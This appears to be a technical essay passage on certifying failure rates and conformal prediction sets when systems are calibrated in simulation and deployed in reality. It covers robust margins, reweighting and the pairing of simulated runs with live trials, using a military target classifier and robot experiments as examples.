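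The University of Pennsylvania lecture puts error bars on every measured rate and carries them through the equations to get an interval for each weight. Rejection sampling then uses the least favourable weights within those intervals, so the final guarantee has a stated confidence. For covariate shift, the lecture gives only heuristic intervals.

The intervals can be wide. With 3,000 field images, the standard 99 percent confidence interval for the share labelled as tanks runs from 22 to 28 percent. Even if the classifier's error rates are known exactly, the true share of tanks could then be anywhere from about 3 to 11 percent.

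Those rates come from renderings. The calculation assumes that they hold in the field, and its error bars don't include the possibility that they don't. If the classifier labels 25 percent of real buses as tanks, instead of 20 percent, then a city with no tanks would produce the same field result.

### What no weight can repair

Weights change how much each simulated case counts, but not its label. Suppose 5 percent of the white pickup trucks in the simulator carry fighters, and at the front 60 percent do. If pickups are ten times as common at the front as in the simulator, the developer can count each simulated pickup ten times, but still only 5 percent of them will carry fighters, so the threshold will be set for the wrong percentage. The methods for estimating w all rely on unlabelled footage, which cannot reveal a concept shift such as this one.

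Reweighting also cannot account for images that the simulator never produces, such as those of the caged tank, because there are no simulated cases to weight more heavily. A developer can at most count all such images as misses. If they make up 3 percent of deployment images, the prediction sets must cover 92.8 percent of the rest to reach 90 percent overall, and the developer cannot guarantee an error rate below 3 percent.

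That requires knowing the 3 percent. A classifier that distinguishes simulated from field images may pick out the caged tanks, but if the renderer omits the camera's noise, it will pick out ordinary tanks just as confidently.

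## Adding a margin for a limited gap between simulation and reality

Reweighting corrects for a gap between simulation and reality that the developer can describe. Often, though, the developer can say only that the simulator is roughly right. For this case, the developer can use robust conformal prediction, which relies on an assumed limit on the size of the gap. The developer chooses a measure of distance between distributions, assumes that the real distribution lies within a distance ε (the shift margin) of the simulated one, and sets the threshold for the worst distribution within that distance. Because the distance is measured between joint distributions of images and labels, the guarantee can cover concept shift as well as covariate shift.

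### Total variation and the loss of coverage

The simplest result uses total variation distance, which also limits the coverage lost to wrong weights. Suppose the developer has computed a threshold from 1,000 renderings. The next score falling at or below this threshold is an event, so its probability can differ between renderings and real images by at most ε. If it is 90 percent for renderings, it is at least 90 percent minus ε for real images. Averaging over all possible calibration sets gives

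coverage in the field ≥ 1 − α − ε.

Clarke and Stellato (2026), in *Conformal Prediction for Early Stopping in Mixed Integer Optimization*, prove the result this way for software that decides when to stop a long calculation. They show that the same subtraction works for a single calibration set. A developer who uses the 916th smallest of 1,000 scores can be 95 percent confident that coverage is at least 90 percent in simulation, and therefore at least 90 percent minus ε in the field.

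To restore coverage to 1−α, the developer calibrates for a miss rate of α−ε. With α = 0.1 and ε = 0.05, the threshold is the 951st smallest score instead of the 901st. If ε is as large as α, no finite threshold is enough and every prediction set contains every class. A target miss rate of 1 percent therefore allows only a gap smaller than one percentage point.

This result is the best possible without further assumptions, because the real distribution might differ from the simulated one by turning a share ε of covered cases into misses. But it doesn't require overlap. If 3 percent of field images show caged tanks and the rest are distributed like the simulator's images, the distance is at most 0.03, however badly the classifier handles cages.

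Sensor noise is harder to accommodate. If every real image contains noise that no rendering has, the two sets of images don't overlap and their total variation distance is 1, the maximum. The developer can avoid this problem by measuring the distance between scores instead. Each score is computed from an image and its label, so the score distributions can't be further apart than the distributions of labelled images. Coverage depends only on the probability that a score falls at or below a threshold. The largest drop in this probability from simulation to deployment, over all thresholds, is the one-sided Kolmogorov–Smirnov distance, and the proof also works with this distance. It counts only shifts towards higher scores, so a deployment that is easier than the simulation adds nothing to the margin.

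Even by this lenient measure, real gaps can be large. When Chenni and colleagues calibrated their spacecraft estimator for 80 percent coverage on renderings, it covered 10.6 percent of the sunlamp photographs. A drop of about 69 points at one threshold means ε is at least about 0.69.

Two sets of real data can also differ by more than a typical target error rate. *Robust Validation* (Cauchois, Gupta and colleagues, 2020) cites an experiment in which researchers rebuilt the test set of ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs, following the original procedure. Published classifiers were more than 11 percentage points less accurate on the new test set. The probability of a correct answer therefore changed by more than 0.11, so the total variation distance between the old and new test sets is at least about 0.11. A developer who wanted α = 0.1 and used that margin would get prediction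 sets containing every class, because the margin is larger than α.

### When some calibration cases are closer to deployment than others

Calibration data may come from several places, such as an old simulator, a newer one and last month's flights. *Conformal prediction beyond exchangeability* (2022), by Barber and colleagues, gives a bound for this situation. The developer gives each calibration case a weight w_i between 0 and 1, fixed in advance, while the new case has weight 1. In the notation of *Non-Exchangeable Conformal Risk Control* (2023), the bound is

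coverage ≥ 1 − α − Σ w̃_i d_i, where w̃_i = w_i / (1 + w_1 + … + w_n).

Here d_i measures, in total variation distance, how much swapping case i with the new case changes the joint distribution of the sequence of n+1 cases. If the data are exchangeable, every d_i is zero and the weights do not reduce coverage.

The proof adapts the rank argument. Among all n+1 cases, those above the weighted threshold have at most a fraction α of the total weight. Swapping the new case with case i changes the probability of any event by at most d_i, so the new case's chance of being above the threshold exceeds case i's chance by at most d_i. Averaging this inequality over all cases with weights w̃_i gives the bound.

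For 1,000 independent renderings that all come from one simulator, this bound is weaker than the simple one. If each rendering is at distance ε from the new case, swapping the two can change the sequence by up to 2ε − ε², which is nearly twice ε. The bound is more useful when the distances differ. Suppose 900 renderings are at distance 0.2 from deployment and 100 images from recent flights are at distance 0.02. With equal weights and α = 0.1, the guaranteed coverage is about 57 percent. Lowering the weight of each rendering to 0.02, while keeping each flight image at 1, raises it to about 81 percent.

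The 100 flight images alone would guarantee 88 percent by the simple argument, so the renderings help only if 100 cases are too few for the target error rate. The bound also holds for dependent data, so it suits gradual change. Angelopoulos and colleagues recommend giving more recent data more weight.

### Limits on the average likelihood ratio

Under total variation, the real distribution can contain things that the simulator never produces. Other distances rule this out and give a better bound. Cauchois and colleagues use the family of f-divergences. Each is the average of f(w) over the simulated distribution, where w is the likelihood ratio of a case and f is a function that is zero at w = 1. With f(w) = w ln w, this is the Kullback–Leibler divergence.

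To find the worst case, Cauchois and colleagues reduce the problem to one about two biased coins. Suppose a threshold covers a share β of simulated cases, and replace each case by a coin that shows only whether the set covered it. This cannot increase the divergence. If coverage in the field is z, the two coins differ by

β f(z/β) + (1−β) f((1−z)/(1−β)),

and this must be no more than ε. The smallest z that satisfies the condition is the worst-case coverage, g(β). A distribution that makes all misses more common by one common factor, and all covered cases less common by another, has exactly this coverage, so the bound is the best possible.

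For example, if a threshold covers 90 percent of renderings and the Kullback–Leibler limit is 0.01, coverage in the field can fall to 85.5 percent, with misses 1.45 times as common as in simulation. To guarantee 90 percent, the developer has to find the β for which g(β) = 0.9. This β is 93.7 percent, and with 1,000 calibration cases the threshold becomes the 939th smallest score. The function g depends only on f and ε, so the developer can compute it without knowing anything about the classifier or its scores.

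Total variation fits the same formula with f(w) = ½|w−1|, which gives g(β) = β − ε, as Hashemi, Lindemann and Deshmukh (2024) point out in *Statistical Reachability Analysis of Stochastic Cyber-Physical Systems under Distribution Shift*. For the Kullback–Leibler divergence and the others that Cauchois and colleagues analyse, f grows faster than w, so the divergence is infinite if even one field image in a million is of a kind that the simulator cannot produce. The caged tank therefore rules out a Kullback–Leibler margin for images, although a finite one may still exist for scores.

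### Small movements in every score

A third approach suits a simulator that gets everything slightly wrong. *Conformal Prediction under Lévy-Prokhorov Distribution Shifts* (Aolaritei, Jordan and colleagues, 2025) allows every case to move by up to a distance d, and then a share ε of cases to change in any way. This reduces to a limit on total variation when d = 0, and to a limit on the ∞-Wasserstein distance, and so on the largest movement of any case, when ε = 0.

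Limits on images and labels can be translated into limits on scores, where the effect on the threshold is easy to derive. If each simulated score is paired with a real one so that all but a share ε of the pairs differ by at most d, then, apart from those exceptions, every simulated score at or below t has a real partner at or below t + d. So the share of real scores at or below t + d is at least the share of simulated scores at or below t, minus ε. The developer therefore takes the threshold for a miss rate of α − ε and adds d. If the 951st smallest score is 0.88 and scores may move by up to 0.05, the new threshold is 0.93, and the prediction set includes every class with a softmax output of at least 0.07.

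The extra limit matters most when scores are bunched together. For the search-and-rescue robot of Argüello Ron and colleagues, 87 percent of the calibration scores were within one ten-millionth of 1. If every score dropped by 0.000001, the total variation distance would be at least 0.87, but d = 0.000001 would describe the same change.

Starting from images is riskier, because a limit on how much pixels change gives a useful limit on scores only if the score changes gradually with the image. Aolaritei and colleagues mention adversarial perturbations, small deliberate changes to an image that can completely alter a network's answer.

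The ordinary Wasserstein distance limits the average movement of the scores instead of the largest, but it fits the same scheme. If scores move by 0.005 on average, at most a tenth of them can move by more than 0.05. The developer would then use d = 0.05 and ε = 0.1, but this ε is already too large for a target error rate of 10 percent.

### A margin on the failure probability

The same idea applies to whole engagements. Vincent and colleagues assume that the real distribution of costs is within a one-sided Kolmogorov–Smirnov distance ε of the simulated one. If the cost is 1 for a failure and 0 otherwise, this means only that the real failure probability exceeds the simulated one by at most ε. With k failures in n runs, the robust bound is the largest q′ for which

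Bin(k; n, q′ − ε) ≥ δ,

which is the ordinary binomial bound plus ε. After 3,000 runs without a failure, a margin of 0.02 turns 0.10 percent into 2.10 percent.

Vincent and colleagues also calculate how much confidence the developer loses by ignoring the gap. Suppose the failure probability is 0.05 percent in the simulator and 0.15 percent in reality. The ordinary bound is too low only if none of the 3,000 runs fails, since a single failure raises it to 0.16 percent. At the simulated rate, 3,000 runs pass without a failure 22 percent of the time. The gap of 0.1 percentage points therefore lowers the actual confidence to 78 percent, while the developer still believes it is 95 percent.

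To bound a quantile of the cost, the developer adds the margin to the quantile's level, not to the bound itself. For example, to find a distance that 99 percent of real engagements stay within, the developer has to bound the simulated quantile at level 0.99 + ε. With 3,000 runs and ε = 0.005, the bound is the 9th largest simulated distance, instead of the 21st with no margin. With ε = 0.01, the level reaches 1 and no simulated distance is large enough, because the worst 1 percent of real engagements may all be worse than anything in the simulator.

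Vincent and colleagues tested the failure bound on a simulated four-legged robot with a random starting position. The starting position varied by different amounts in the "simulator" used to compute the bound and the "reality" to which it was applied. They used margins of 0, 0.05, 0.10 and 0.15 and computed each bound 1,000 times. Whenever the gap between the simulated and real failure probabilities was within the margin, the bound held at least as often as its stated confidence level. In a related test of a quantile bound on a two-legged runner, more variation than expected lowered the confidence and less variation raised it.

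Both "realities" were the same physics simulator with one number changed. The tests confirm the formulas but can't show how large ε should be for a physical robot. Margins of 5 to 15 percentage points would also far exceed any failure rate that a weapon programme could accept.

### Why the choice of distance decides the answer for rare failures

The 0.10 percent bound from 3,000 failure-free simulated runs can lead to very different bounds for the field, depending on which measure of distance between simulation and the field the developer limits. Each field bound keeps the 95 percent confidence because it holds whenever the simulated failure probability is at most 0.10 percent.

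A total variation or Kolmogorov–Smirnov margin of 0.02 allows for any 2 percent of engagements to become failures in reality. Adding this to the 0.10 percent bound from simulation gives a bound of 2.10 percent.

A Kullback–Leibler limit of 0.01 requires the coin argument again, with failures in the place of misses. The real failure probability q must satisfy

q ln(q/0.001) + (1−q) ln((1−q)/0.999) ≤ 0.01.

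The left side is 0.0097 at q = 0.0080 and 0.0101 at q = 0.0082, so the bound is about 0.8 percent.

A limit on the likelihood ratio itself is the easiest to apply. If no kind of engagement is more than 5 times as common in the field as in the simulator, failures can't be either, so the bound is 5 × 0.10 = 0.50 percent.

These three limits are different assumptions, so the last one's lower answer is not by itself a reason to prefer it. The main difference between them appears when the developer runs more simulations. The table gives 95 percent upper bounds on the failure probability, assuming no failures in the simulations.

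| Simulated runs | In the simulator | Total variation at most 0.02 | Kullback–Leibler at most 0.01 | Likelihood ratio at most 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3,000 | 0.10% | 2.10% | 0.8% | 0.50% |
| 30,000 | 0.010% | 2.01% | 0.38% | 0.050% |
| 300,000 | 0.0010% | 2.00% | 0.23% | 0.0050% |

With an additive margin, a hundred times as many runs lower the bound by a tenth of a percentage point. The Kullback–Leibler bound does fall, but it is 8 times the simulated figure in the first row and over 200 times in the last. The divergence is an average over all cases, and failures are so rare that they could be far more common in reality without changing the average much. Keeping the bound to five times the simulated figure would require a divergence limit of about 0.004 in the first row and 0.00004 in the last. Only a limit on the likelihood ratio keeps the bound proportional to the simulated figure,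 because it constrains every kind of engagement separately.

The limit has to hold for the kind of engagement most under-represented in the simulation. In the earlier example, dusk scenes were 1 percent of the simulation and half of deployment, so the largest ratio of deployment share to simulation share is 50 and the bound is 5.0 percent. Rejection sampling, which used the exact ratio for every scene, gave 4.9 percent, so knowing only the largest ratio raises the bound by about 0.1 percentage points in this example.

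The ratio limit fails without overlap. If the simulation contains no caged tanks, a single one in combat makes the ratio infinite. As with prediction sets, the developer can count all such cases as failures. If they make up 3 percent of engagements and the limit of 5 holds for the rest, the bound is 3 + 0.50 = 3.5 percent.

Limiting how far real outcomes can differ from simulated ones can also keep the bound on the failure probability low. Suppose a munition fails if it lands more than 10 metres from its aim point, and real miss distances differ from simulated ones by at most 2 metres. The developer can then count every simulated miss of more than 8 metres as a failure. If there are none in 3,000 runs, the real failure probability is at most 0.10 percent, with no margin added to that figure. Assuming such a limit seems natural for the flight of a munition with well-understood physics. It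 makes less sense for a classifier that mistakes a bus for a tank, because the munition may land exactly on its aim point and still hit the wrong target.

### Margins in flight and driving simulations

Engineers have used these margins mainly to predict motion. In runtime monitoring, which Lindemann and colleagues call online verification, software observes part of a vehicle's path and checks whether every plausible continuation is safe. Conformal prediction puts a region around the predicted path, and continuations within that region count as plausible. Zhao and colleagues enlarged such regions with an f-divergence margin so that the regions hold at all times and for all surrounding vehicles at once.

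Hashemi and colleagues do the same before deployment. They train a neural network on simulated paths and surround its predictions with a tube that should contain the whole real path. A path's nonconformity score is its largest scaled prediction error across all moments and all components, such as height or speed. Because each path has a single score, the developer doesn't need a separate guarantee for each moment.

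Hashemi and colleagues tested the method on a simulated quadcopter hovering for five seconds and on an unstable oscillator. In each case, "reality" was the same model with stronger random noise. They fixed the margin first, then chose a noise level at which the total variation distance between the two score distributions, estimated from 300,000 paths, was slightly below the margin. The table gives the share of "real" paths whose score stayed below the threshold.

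| System | Noise variance compared with simulator | Measured distance | Margin ε | Promised coverage | Coverage without margin | Coverage with margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quadcopter | 1.8 times | 0.14 | 0.15 | 80% | 70.9% | 88.6% |
| Quadcopter | 2.2 times | 0.24 | 0.25 | 70% | 49.6% | 80.5% |
| Oscillator | 1.9 times | 0.21 | 0.225 | 77% | 55.7% | 95.9% |

Coverage reached the promised level every time with the margin and never with ordinary calibration. The coverage lost to the shift depended on the threshold. For the oscillator, ordinary calibration aimed for 77 percent coverage and lost 21 points, about as much as the measured total variation distance, so the bound based on that distance can be almost exact. The robust threshold, which covered 99.5 percent in simulation, lost fewer than 4 points. A developer can't rely on the loss being that small, because the spacecraft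 estimators lost far more at thresholds set for 90 percent coverage.

However, roughly doubling the noise was enough to lower the guarantee to between 70 and 80 percent, and nobody could fly 300,000 real missions to measure the distance between simulation and reality.

A more promising idea is to make the simulated data resemble current conditions first, then use a margin only for the remaining gap. Rahaman, Deshmukh and colleagues tried this in *When Environments Shift* (2026) with a simulated vehicle that has to avoid two others in a two-lane corridor. The other vehicles behaved differently in each of ten test environments, and the planner could observe their average sideways speed, which gave a clue to their behavior. A diffusion model, a type of neural network that generates synthetic data, learned how prediction errors depend on this speed. During driving, it generated new calibration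 scores for the speed just observed.

Rahaman and colleagues compared four versions of the planner at a target of 90 percent. With calibration data from a single fixed environment, a planner that chose its whole path at the start often broke the safety limit. Synthetic data matched to current conditions still left some violations. With an added ∞-Wasserstein margin, the planner reached the target in all ten environments and was almost always safe, whether they estimated the margin from test data or calculated it from the diffusion model's own error. Each planning step took less than half a second when it included generating 500 to 1,000 synthetic scores, compared with 42 milliseconds for planning alone.

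Planners that continually revised their path had fewer collisions even where coverage was poor, so low coverage doesn't always lead to a collision. The diffusion model had trained on five of the ten environments, and four of the other five lay between those in how far the vehicles moved sideways. The experiment therefore shows that the method can interpolate between known conditions, but a new enemy tactic could lie well outside them.

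### Where ε comes from

All these guarantees depend on the size of the shift from simulation to reality, which can't be measured in the simulator. Rahaman and colleagues accept that nobody can know this size without prior knowledge, and suggest that engineers might tune it by experience. Hashemi and colleagues could set it in advance only because they built their "reality" to fit it. Cauchois and colleagues propose a way to estimate plausible shifts but call it "still heuristic".

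Vincent and colleagues suggest taking ε from past experience or from a comparison of simulated and real trials. Past experience can be a poor guide even when the object, network and laboratory stay the same. In the spacecraft tests with an 80 percent target, coverage fell by about 49 points under the lightbox's diffuse light and 69 points under the sunlamp. A margin taken from the lightbox would have been far too small for the sunlamp.

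Suppose a developer wants to use live trials to justify an additive margin of 0.02 for a failure probability that is almost zero in simulation. The developer must then show that the real failure probability is at most about 2 percent. A run of 149 live trials without a failure would show this, but it already gives a bound of 2 percent by the binomial formula, and adding the simulator's 0.10 percent only makes the bound worse. Live trials can be much more informative when the developer pairs each one with a simulation of the same engagement.

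The objection that ε is unknowable is therefore correct for the margins that are easiest to use. Defenders of robust bounds can reply that every use of simulated evidence assumes something about the gap, and that an ordinary bound assumes it is zero. Writing down ε at least lets others criticize the assumption. The developer can also start from an acceptable failure rate and calculate how much shift the system could tolerate.

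Suppose the requirement is a failure probability of at most 1 percent, and 3,000 simulated runs have produced no failures. The requirement still holds in the field with 95 percent confidence if the total variation distance is at most 0.009, if the Kullback–Leibler divergence is at most 0.014, or if no kind of engagement is more than 10 times as common in the field as in the simulator. With 30,000 runs and no failures, the limit on total variation distance hardly changes, the limit on Kullback–Leibler divergence rises to 0.036, and the limit on the ratio rises to 100.

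Such a statement is more useful if someone can judge whether the limit is realistic. A total variation distance of 0.009 means fewer than one engagement in a hundred may be unlike anything in the simulation, and an experienced officer could reasonably call that unrealistic. It is hard to imagine evidence that would persuade anyone that a Kullback–Leibler divergence is below 0.014. Logs of past operations can help someone judge a limit on the ratio, at least for conditions such as light, range and vehicle type. A ratio between conditions also stays the same when the developer updates the software, whereas a distance between scores is specific to one classifier and can grow as that classifier improves in simulation, as it did in Dolgov's tests.

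Like weighting by conditions, a limit on this ratio assumes that the system fails equally often in the simulator and in the field under the same conditions. If real infrared noise makes the classifier fail three times as often at dusk as on rendered dusk scenes, a ratio limit of 10 between conditions allows a thirtyfold increase in failures. The 0.10 percent from 3,000 clean runs then becomes 3 percent, and the system no longer meets the requirement.

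## Combining many simulated runs with a few live trials

A margin for the gap between simulation and reality is a guess until someone tests the physical system. Suppose a developer stages 60 live trials on a range and none of them fails. The binomial formula then bounds the failure probability at 1 − 0.05^(1/60), or 4.9 percent, with 95 percent confidence. A single failure would raise the bound to 7.7 percent. The calculation uses only live trials, so the bound doesn't depend on the simulator's accuracy. But a bound of 1 percent requires 299 live trials without a failure, and a bound of 0.1 percent requires 2,995. A developer who already has 3,000 simulated runs without a failure will want to know whether they can replace some of those live trials.

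Simulated runs can't lower the 4.9 percent bound unless the developer assumes something about the simulator's accuracy. Suppose a formula gave a bound of 4 percent after 60 live trials and 3,000 simulated runs with no failures. A system that actually fails in 4.5 percent of engagements would get through 60 live trials without a failure 6.3 percent of the time. If the simulator is so crude that it never produces a failure, the formula would give a wrong bound in all of those cases, which is more often than the 5 percent allowed. The same argument rules out every bound below 4.9 percent. It also applies if the developer simulates the same engagements staged on the range, because those simulations would show no failures either.

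Even without any assumption about their accuracy, simulated runs can make prediction sets from a handful of real cases more dependable and estimates of an average more precise.

### Prediction sets from 15 real cases

With 15 labelled live images, ordinary conformal prediction can't reach 95 percent coverage except by returning every class, because the minimum is 19 cases. Bashari, Lotan and colleagues (2025), in *Synthetic-Powered Predictive Inference*, add a large set of synthetic cases and still guarantee a minimum coverage, however bad the synthetic cases are. With 15 real cases, 1,000 synthetic ones and a target of 95 percent, the method works as follows:

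1. The new case's score, together with the 15 real scores, makes 16 ranks. For each rank, the developer calculates where a score of that rank would probably fall among the 1,000 synthetic scores if real and synthetic scores had the same distribution. This range is the rank's window. A setting β, here 0.4, is the permitted chance of falling outside it. The second-highest of the 16 scores has a window from the 825th to the 950th synthetic score, and the highest has one from the 905th to the 988th.
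2. To decide whether "tank" belongs in the prediction set, the developer computes the score for "tank", finds its rank among the real scores and replaces it with the nearest synthetic score at or below it in that rank's window. A score outside the window moves to the nearer end.
3. "Tank" enters the set if the replacement is no higher than the usual threshold for 1,000 synthetic cases, which is the 951st smallest score.

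Any score that is not the highest of the 16 maps to the 950th smallest synthetic score at most, so its class always enters the set. A score above all 15 real ones adds its class only if it is below the 952nd smallest synthetic score. For these sample sizes, the procedure therefore reduces to a single threshold, the larger of the highest real score and the 952nd smallest synthetic score.

If the new case is exchangeable with the 15 real ones, its score has a 15 in 16 chance of not being the highest of the 16, so coverage is at least 93.75 percent. This argument does not use the synthetic scores.

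A developer could get the same 93.75 percent from the highest real score alone, and in this example the synthetic scores can only make the sets larger. Their benefit is more stable coverage across calibration sets. The coverage of a threshold set by the highest of 15 scores follows a Beta(15, 1) distribution, so one calibration set in 20 gives a true coverage below 82 percent. Synthetic scores that resemble the real ones raise such a low threshold to about the 95 percent level, but synthetic scores that are far too low leave it unchanged.

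The floor also moves in steps of 1/16, so the next step above 93.75 percent is 100 percent, which the method reaches only by returning every class. To get a useful floor between the two, the developer needs as many real cases as ordinary conformal prediction requires.

A weapons developer can tune the synthetic scores to match the real cases without setting any live trials aside for the tuning. The floor still holds because it depends only on ranks among the real cases. Bashari and colleagues suggest rescaling the synthetic scores or keeping only the most similar groups of synthetic cases, provided that the number kept is fixed beforehand. As in any conformal method, the developer must still fix the classifier and its score function beforehand.

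They tested the method 100 times on photographs from 30 classes of ImageNet, using 15 real images and 1,000 pictures from an image generator, at a target of 95 percent. Real images alone gave sets containing every class. In tests with a separate guarantee for each class, generated images alone gave too little coverage for some classes. The combined method gave informative sets, with coverage inside its theoretical limits. Another test had a target of 98 percent and used 1,500 photographs of 100 unrelated classes as the synthetic data. The sets were again smaller than with real images alone, which would have needed 49 cases to exclude any class. But by the same calculation as before, the floor in that test was still 93.75 percent.

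### Paying for help from a simulator

The drop from a target of 95 percent to a floor of 93.75 percent has a more general counterpart in *General Synthetic-Powered Inference* (Bashari, Lee and colleagues, 2025), which proves that synthetic data of unknown quality can help only if the user tolerates a somewhat higher error rate in the worst case. The paper calls this extra tolerance an "admission cost". Its method applies a standard procedure three times: to the real data at the intended error rate, to the real data at the relaxed rate, and to the pooled real and synthetic data at the intended rate.

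This approach also works for acceptance tests. Suppose a buyer wants to accept the system only if its failure probability is below 4 percent, with at most a 5 percent chance of wrongly accepting it. Sixty live trials without a failure are not enough, because a system right at the limit would achieve that 8.6 percent of the time. If the buyer allows an extra 4 percentage points of risk, the system can also pass if the live trials meet the test at a 9 percent error rate and the pooled data meet it at 5 percent. Sixty clean live trials and 3,000 clean simulated runs satisfy both conditions.

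The guaranteed limit on wrong acceptances is now 9 percent, so a buyer whose simulator is useless has only run a live test with lower confidence. If the simulator is accurate, a system that fails in 4 percent of engagements would fail about 120 times in 3,000 simulated runs, and the pooled test would reject it. The simulated runs therefore serve as a further check that can reject a system when its live result is slightly too weak to justify acceptance by itself.

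Visual inspection cannot establish whether synthetic data are good enough for calibration. In one experiment, generated pictures of Siberian huskies looked high in quality, but calibrating on them alone gave only 60 percent coverage on real husky photographs, against a target of 95 percent. The suggested check is to compare average losses on the real and synthetic data and discard the synthetic data if the losses differ significantly. With a few dozen live trials, this check will miss many differences that matter.

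### Simulating each live trial

Pooling treats simulated runs as a separate sample, but a developer can learn more by rebuilding each live trial in the simulator and comparing the two results. *Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators* (Badithela, Snyder and colleagues, 2025) does this with SureSim, a method for estimating a robot's average performance. SureSim applies prediction-powered inference, which uses a small number of true measurements to correct a large number of predictions.

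Suppose a drone's score in each trial is the share of vehicles it identifies correctly. The developer draws n + N scenes at random from the conditions of interest, simulates them all and stages n of them live. The estimate is

average simulated score over all n + N scenes + average of (live score − simulated score) over the n paired scenes.

If the simulated average is 80 percent, and the drone does 8 points worse live than in simulation on the 60 paired scenes, the estimate is 72 percent. This correction removes the simulator's error entirely if the simulator overstates performance by 8 points in every scene. If the error varies from scene to scene, the estimate is still right on average, because the paired scenes are a random selection from the same pool.

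To get an interval, Badithela and colleagues assign each scene a number. A scene that was only simulated gets its simulated score, and a paired scene gets its simulated score plus (n+N)/n times its live score minus its simulated score, with the subtraction done first. The average of these numbers equals the estimate, so a standard method for averages of bounded quantities gives an interval valid at any sample size.

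The width of the interval depends on how much the differences vary. More simulation reduces the uncertainty in the simulated average, but only more live trials can reduce the uncertainty in the correction. If live scores have variance 0.10 and the differences have variance 0.05, each paired trial adds at most about as much precision as two unpaired ones. If the differences vary more than the live scores, the developer gets a narrower interval by ignoring the simulator.

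The experiments used a robot arm that picks up toy kitchen items. The first control program had learned from 200 demonstrations of putting a tomato on a plate, and the test measured how well it handled other objects. Each of 60 objects had a simulated score and a live score. The live score was an average over five starting positions, so the live testing took 300 physical attempts. Adding 700 simulated objects narrowed the 90 percent confidence interval from 0.187 to 0.16, which required about 25 percent fewer live trials than reaching that width with live trials alone. For a second program, a general-purpose robot model called π0, the reduction was a little over 20 percent.

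These gains are modest given how much preparation the simulators took. Based on the measured variances, 0.104 for live scores and 0.054 for differences, the first program would be expected to save nearly half its live trials, but the finite-sample method saves less in exchange for a guarantee. In a test where one simulator stood in for reality and another simulated it, the variance of the differences fell to about a twentieth of the outcome variance. A much more faithful simulator could therefore save far more trials.

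Live trials and simulated runs are hard to pair well because the same robot in the same position may succeed once and fail the next time, and a simulator can't predict which will happen. Badithela and colleagues used the same random seeds in real and simulated trials and averaged each simulated result over 20 slightly different starting positions. They also built a three-dimensional model of every real object from a photograph. *Beyond Binary Success* (2026) uses the same kind of estimator and builds the simulated copy of each real scene from photographs with 3D Gaussian splatting. To reproduce a test-range trial in simulation, the developer would have to record each vehicle's position, the weather, the light and the drone's path.

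The scenes simulated without a live counterpart must also come from the same mix as the live ones. Badithela and colleagues could only approximate this, because their additional objects came from a separate online collection. For π0, the average simulated score was 82.0 percent on the paired objects and 77.2 percent on the additional ones. The live average was 82.5 percent, but the corrected estimate is about 78 percent. The difference could be due to chance or to the additional objects being harder. If they are harder, the correction can't remove the resulting error, because it uses only the paired scenes. A developer who pairs 60 daylight trials and then simulates thousands of dusk scenes would face the same problem on a larger scale.

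### Betting on the next live trial

*Betting for Sim-to-Real Performance Certificates* (Chen and Weng, 2026) uses simulation without pairing. Its "certificate" is an interval that contains the true average with a stated confidence. Chen and Weng build this interval from an imaginary series of bets on the live trials.

Take one candidate value for the failure probability, say μ = 10 percent. A gambler who thinks this value is wrong starts with one unit of money. Before each live trial, the gambler chooses a stake λ, which is positive for a bet on failure and negative for a bet on success. The outcome y is 1 for a failure and 0 otherwise, and the gambler's money is multiplied by

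1 + λ(y − μ).

If the failure probability is 10 percent, y − μ averages zero and the multiplier averages 1, whatever the stake. The game is then fair, and a gambler who can't go into debt has at most a 1 in 20 chance of ever reaching 20 units. The developer therefore rejects the candidate if the money reaches 20 units. The certificate is the range from the lowest remaining candidate to the highest. It excludes the true value only if the gambler reaches 20 units in the fair game for that value, so its confidence level is 95 percent.

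The simulators affect only the gambler's stake, which is won or lost on live outcomes. The developer prepares a set of simulators, each summarized by the average and variance of its outcomes. Before each live trial, the algorithm combines these figures, giving more weight to simulators that predicted earlier live outcomes well, and calculates the stake from the result.

Because of this separation, a poor simulator can't invalidate the certificate. If every simulator in the bank predicts frequent failures and the live trials are clean, the gambler bets on failure and loses money. The test then rejects fewer candidate values and the certificate stays wide, but it is still valid because the game was fair for the true value. The certificate also remains valid if the developer looks at it after every trial and stops at any point, whereas an ordinary binomial bound would not.

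The gambler can't go into debt, so the largest possible bet on success multiplies the money by 1/(1−μ) after each clean trial. After 60 clean trials, this bet yields the 20 units needed to reject every candidate above 4.9 percent, which is exactly the binomial bound. A gambler who stakes half as much can reject only candidates above 9.3 percent. A good simulator can therefore lower the certificate from 9.3 percent towards 4.9 percent, but no simulator can lower it further.

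When outcomes vary more, Chen and Weng's certificates are much narrower than those of older methods. They tested their method on artificial data, a humanoid robot following commands, a mobile arm positioning itself for peg insertion, and a four-legged robot facing a pendulum meant to knock it over. The average reduction in width was 51.6 percent against nine other methods. It was 32 percent with up to 30 trials but only about 10 percent with up to 10, where live data are scarcest.

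For the mobile arm and the four-legged robot, the "simulators" were artificial probability distributions that did not model the robot. The method needs little more than a wide choice of averages and variances, one of which is about right. It is therefore easy to use, but it does not use most of the information a detailed simulator could provide, such as which scenes are hard.

SureSim does use that information, but it needs matched pairs. The 51.6 percent figure excludes SureSim because only the humanoid test had those pairs. Chen and Weng report that in nearly all tests their certificates were narrower than those of every other method except one without guaranteed coverage. The margin method of Vincent and colleagues can give a bound with no live trials, but the bound can be wrong if the simulator is so bad that the real gap is larger than the assumed one. With SureSim and betting, a bad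 simulator leads to wide intervals instead.

### Measuring the gap directly

Live trials can also measure the gap between the simulator and reality, which the developer can then build into the simulation. Akella, Ubellacker and Ames (2022) published an early version of this approach in *Safety-Critical Controller Verification via Sim2Real Gap Quantification*. They put a robot in a random state, gave it a random command and compared its position and heading a fraction of a second later with a simple model's prediction. They took the largest error from N independent measurements as the gap.

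The guarantee is again the zero-failure binomial bound, where a failure is an error larger than any seen so far. With 600 measurements on small wheeled robots, a new error is no larger than the largest one seen with probability at least 99.5 percent, at 95 percent confidence. With 100 measurements on a four-legged robot, that probability is at least 97 percent at the same confidence.

Akella and colleagues then added random disturbances up to the size of the gap to every step of the simulation and looked for a controller that still worked. They showed in simulation, with 95 percent confidence, that the chosen controllers succeeded in at least 99 percent of disturbed runs. In real trials, all 40 runs of the wheeled robots and all 10 of the four-legged robot succeeded. Those results are consistent with 99 percent but can't confirm it, because the real trials alone only bound the failure probability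 at 7.2 percent for the wheeled robots and 25.9 percent for the four-legged one.

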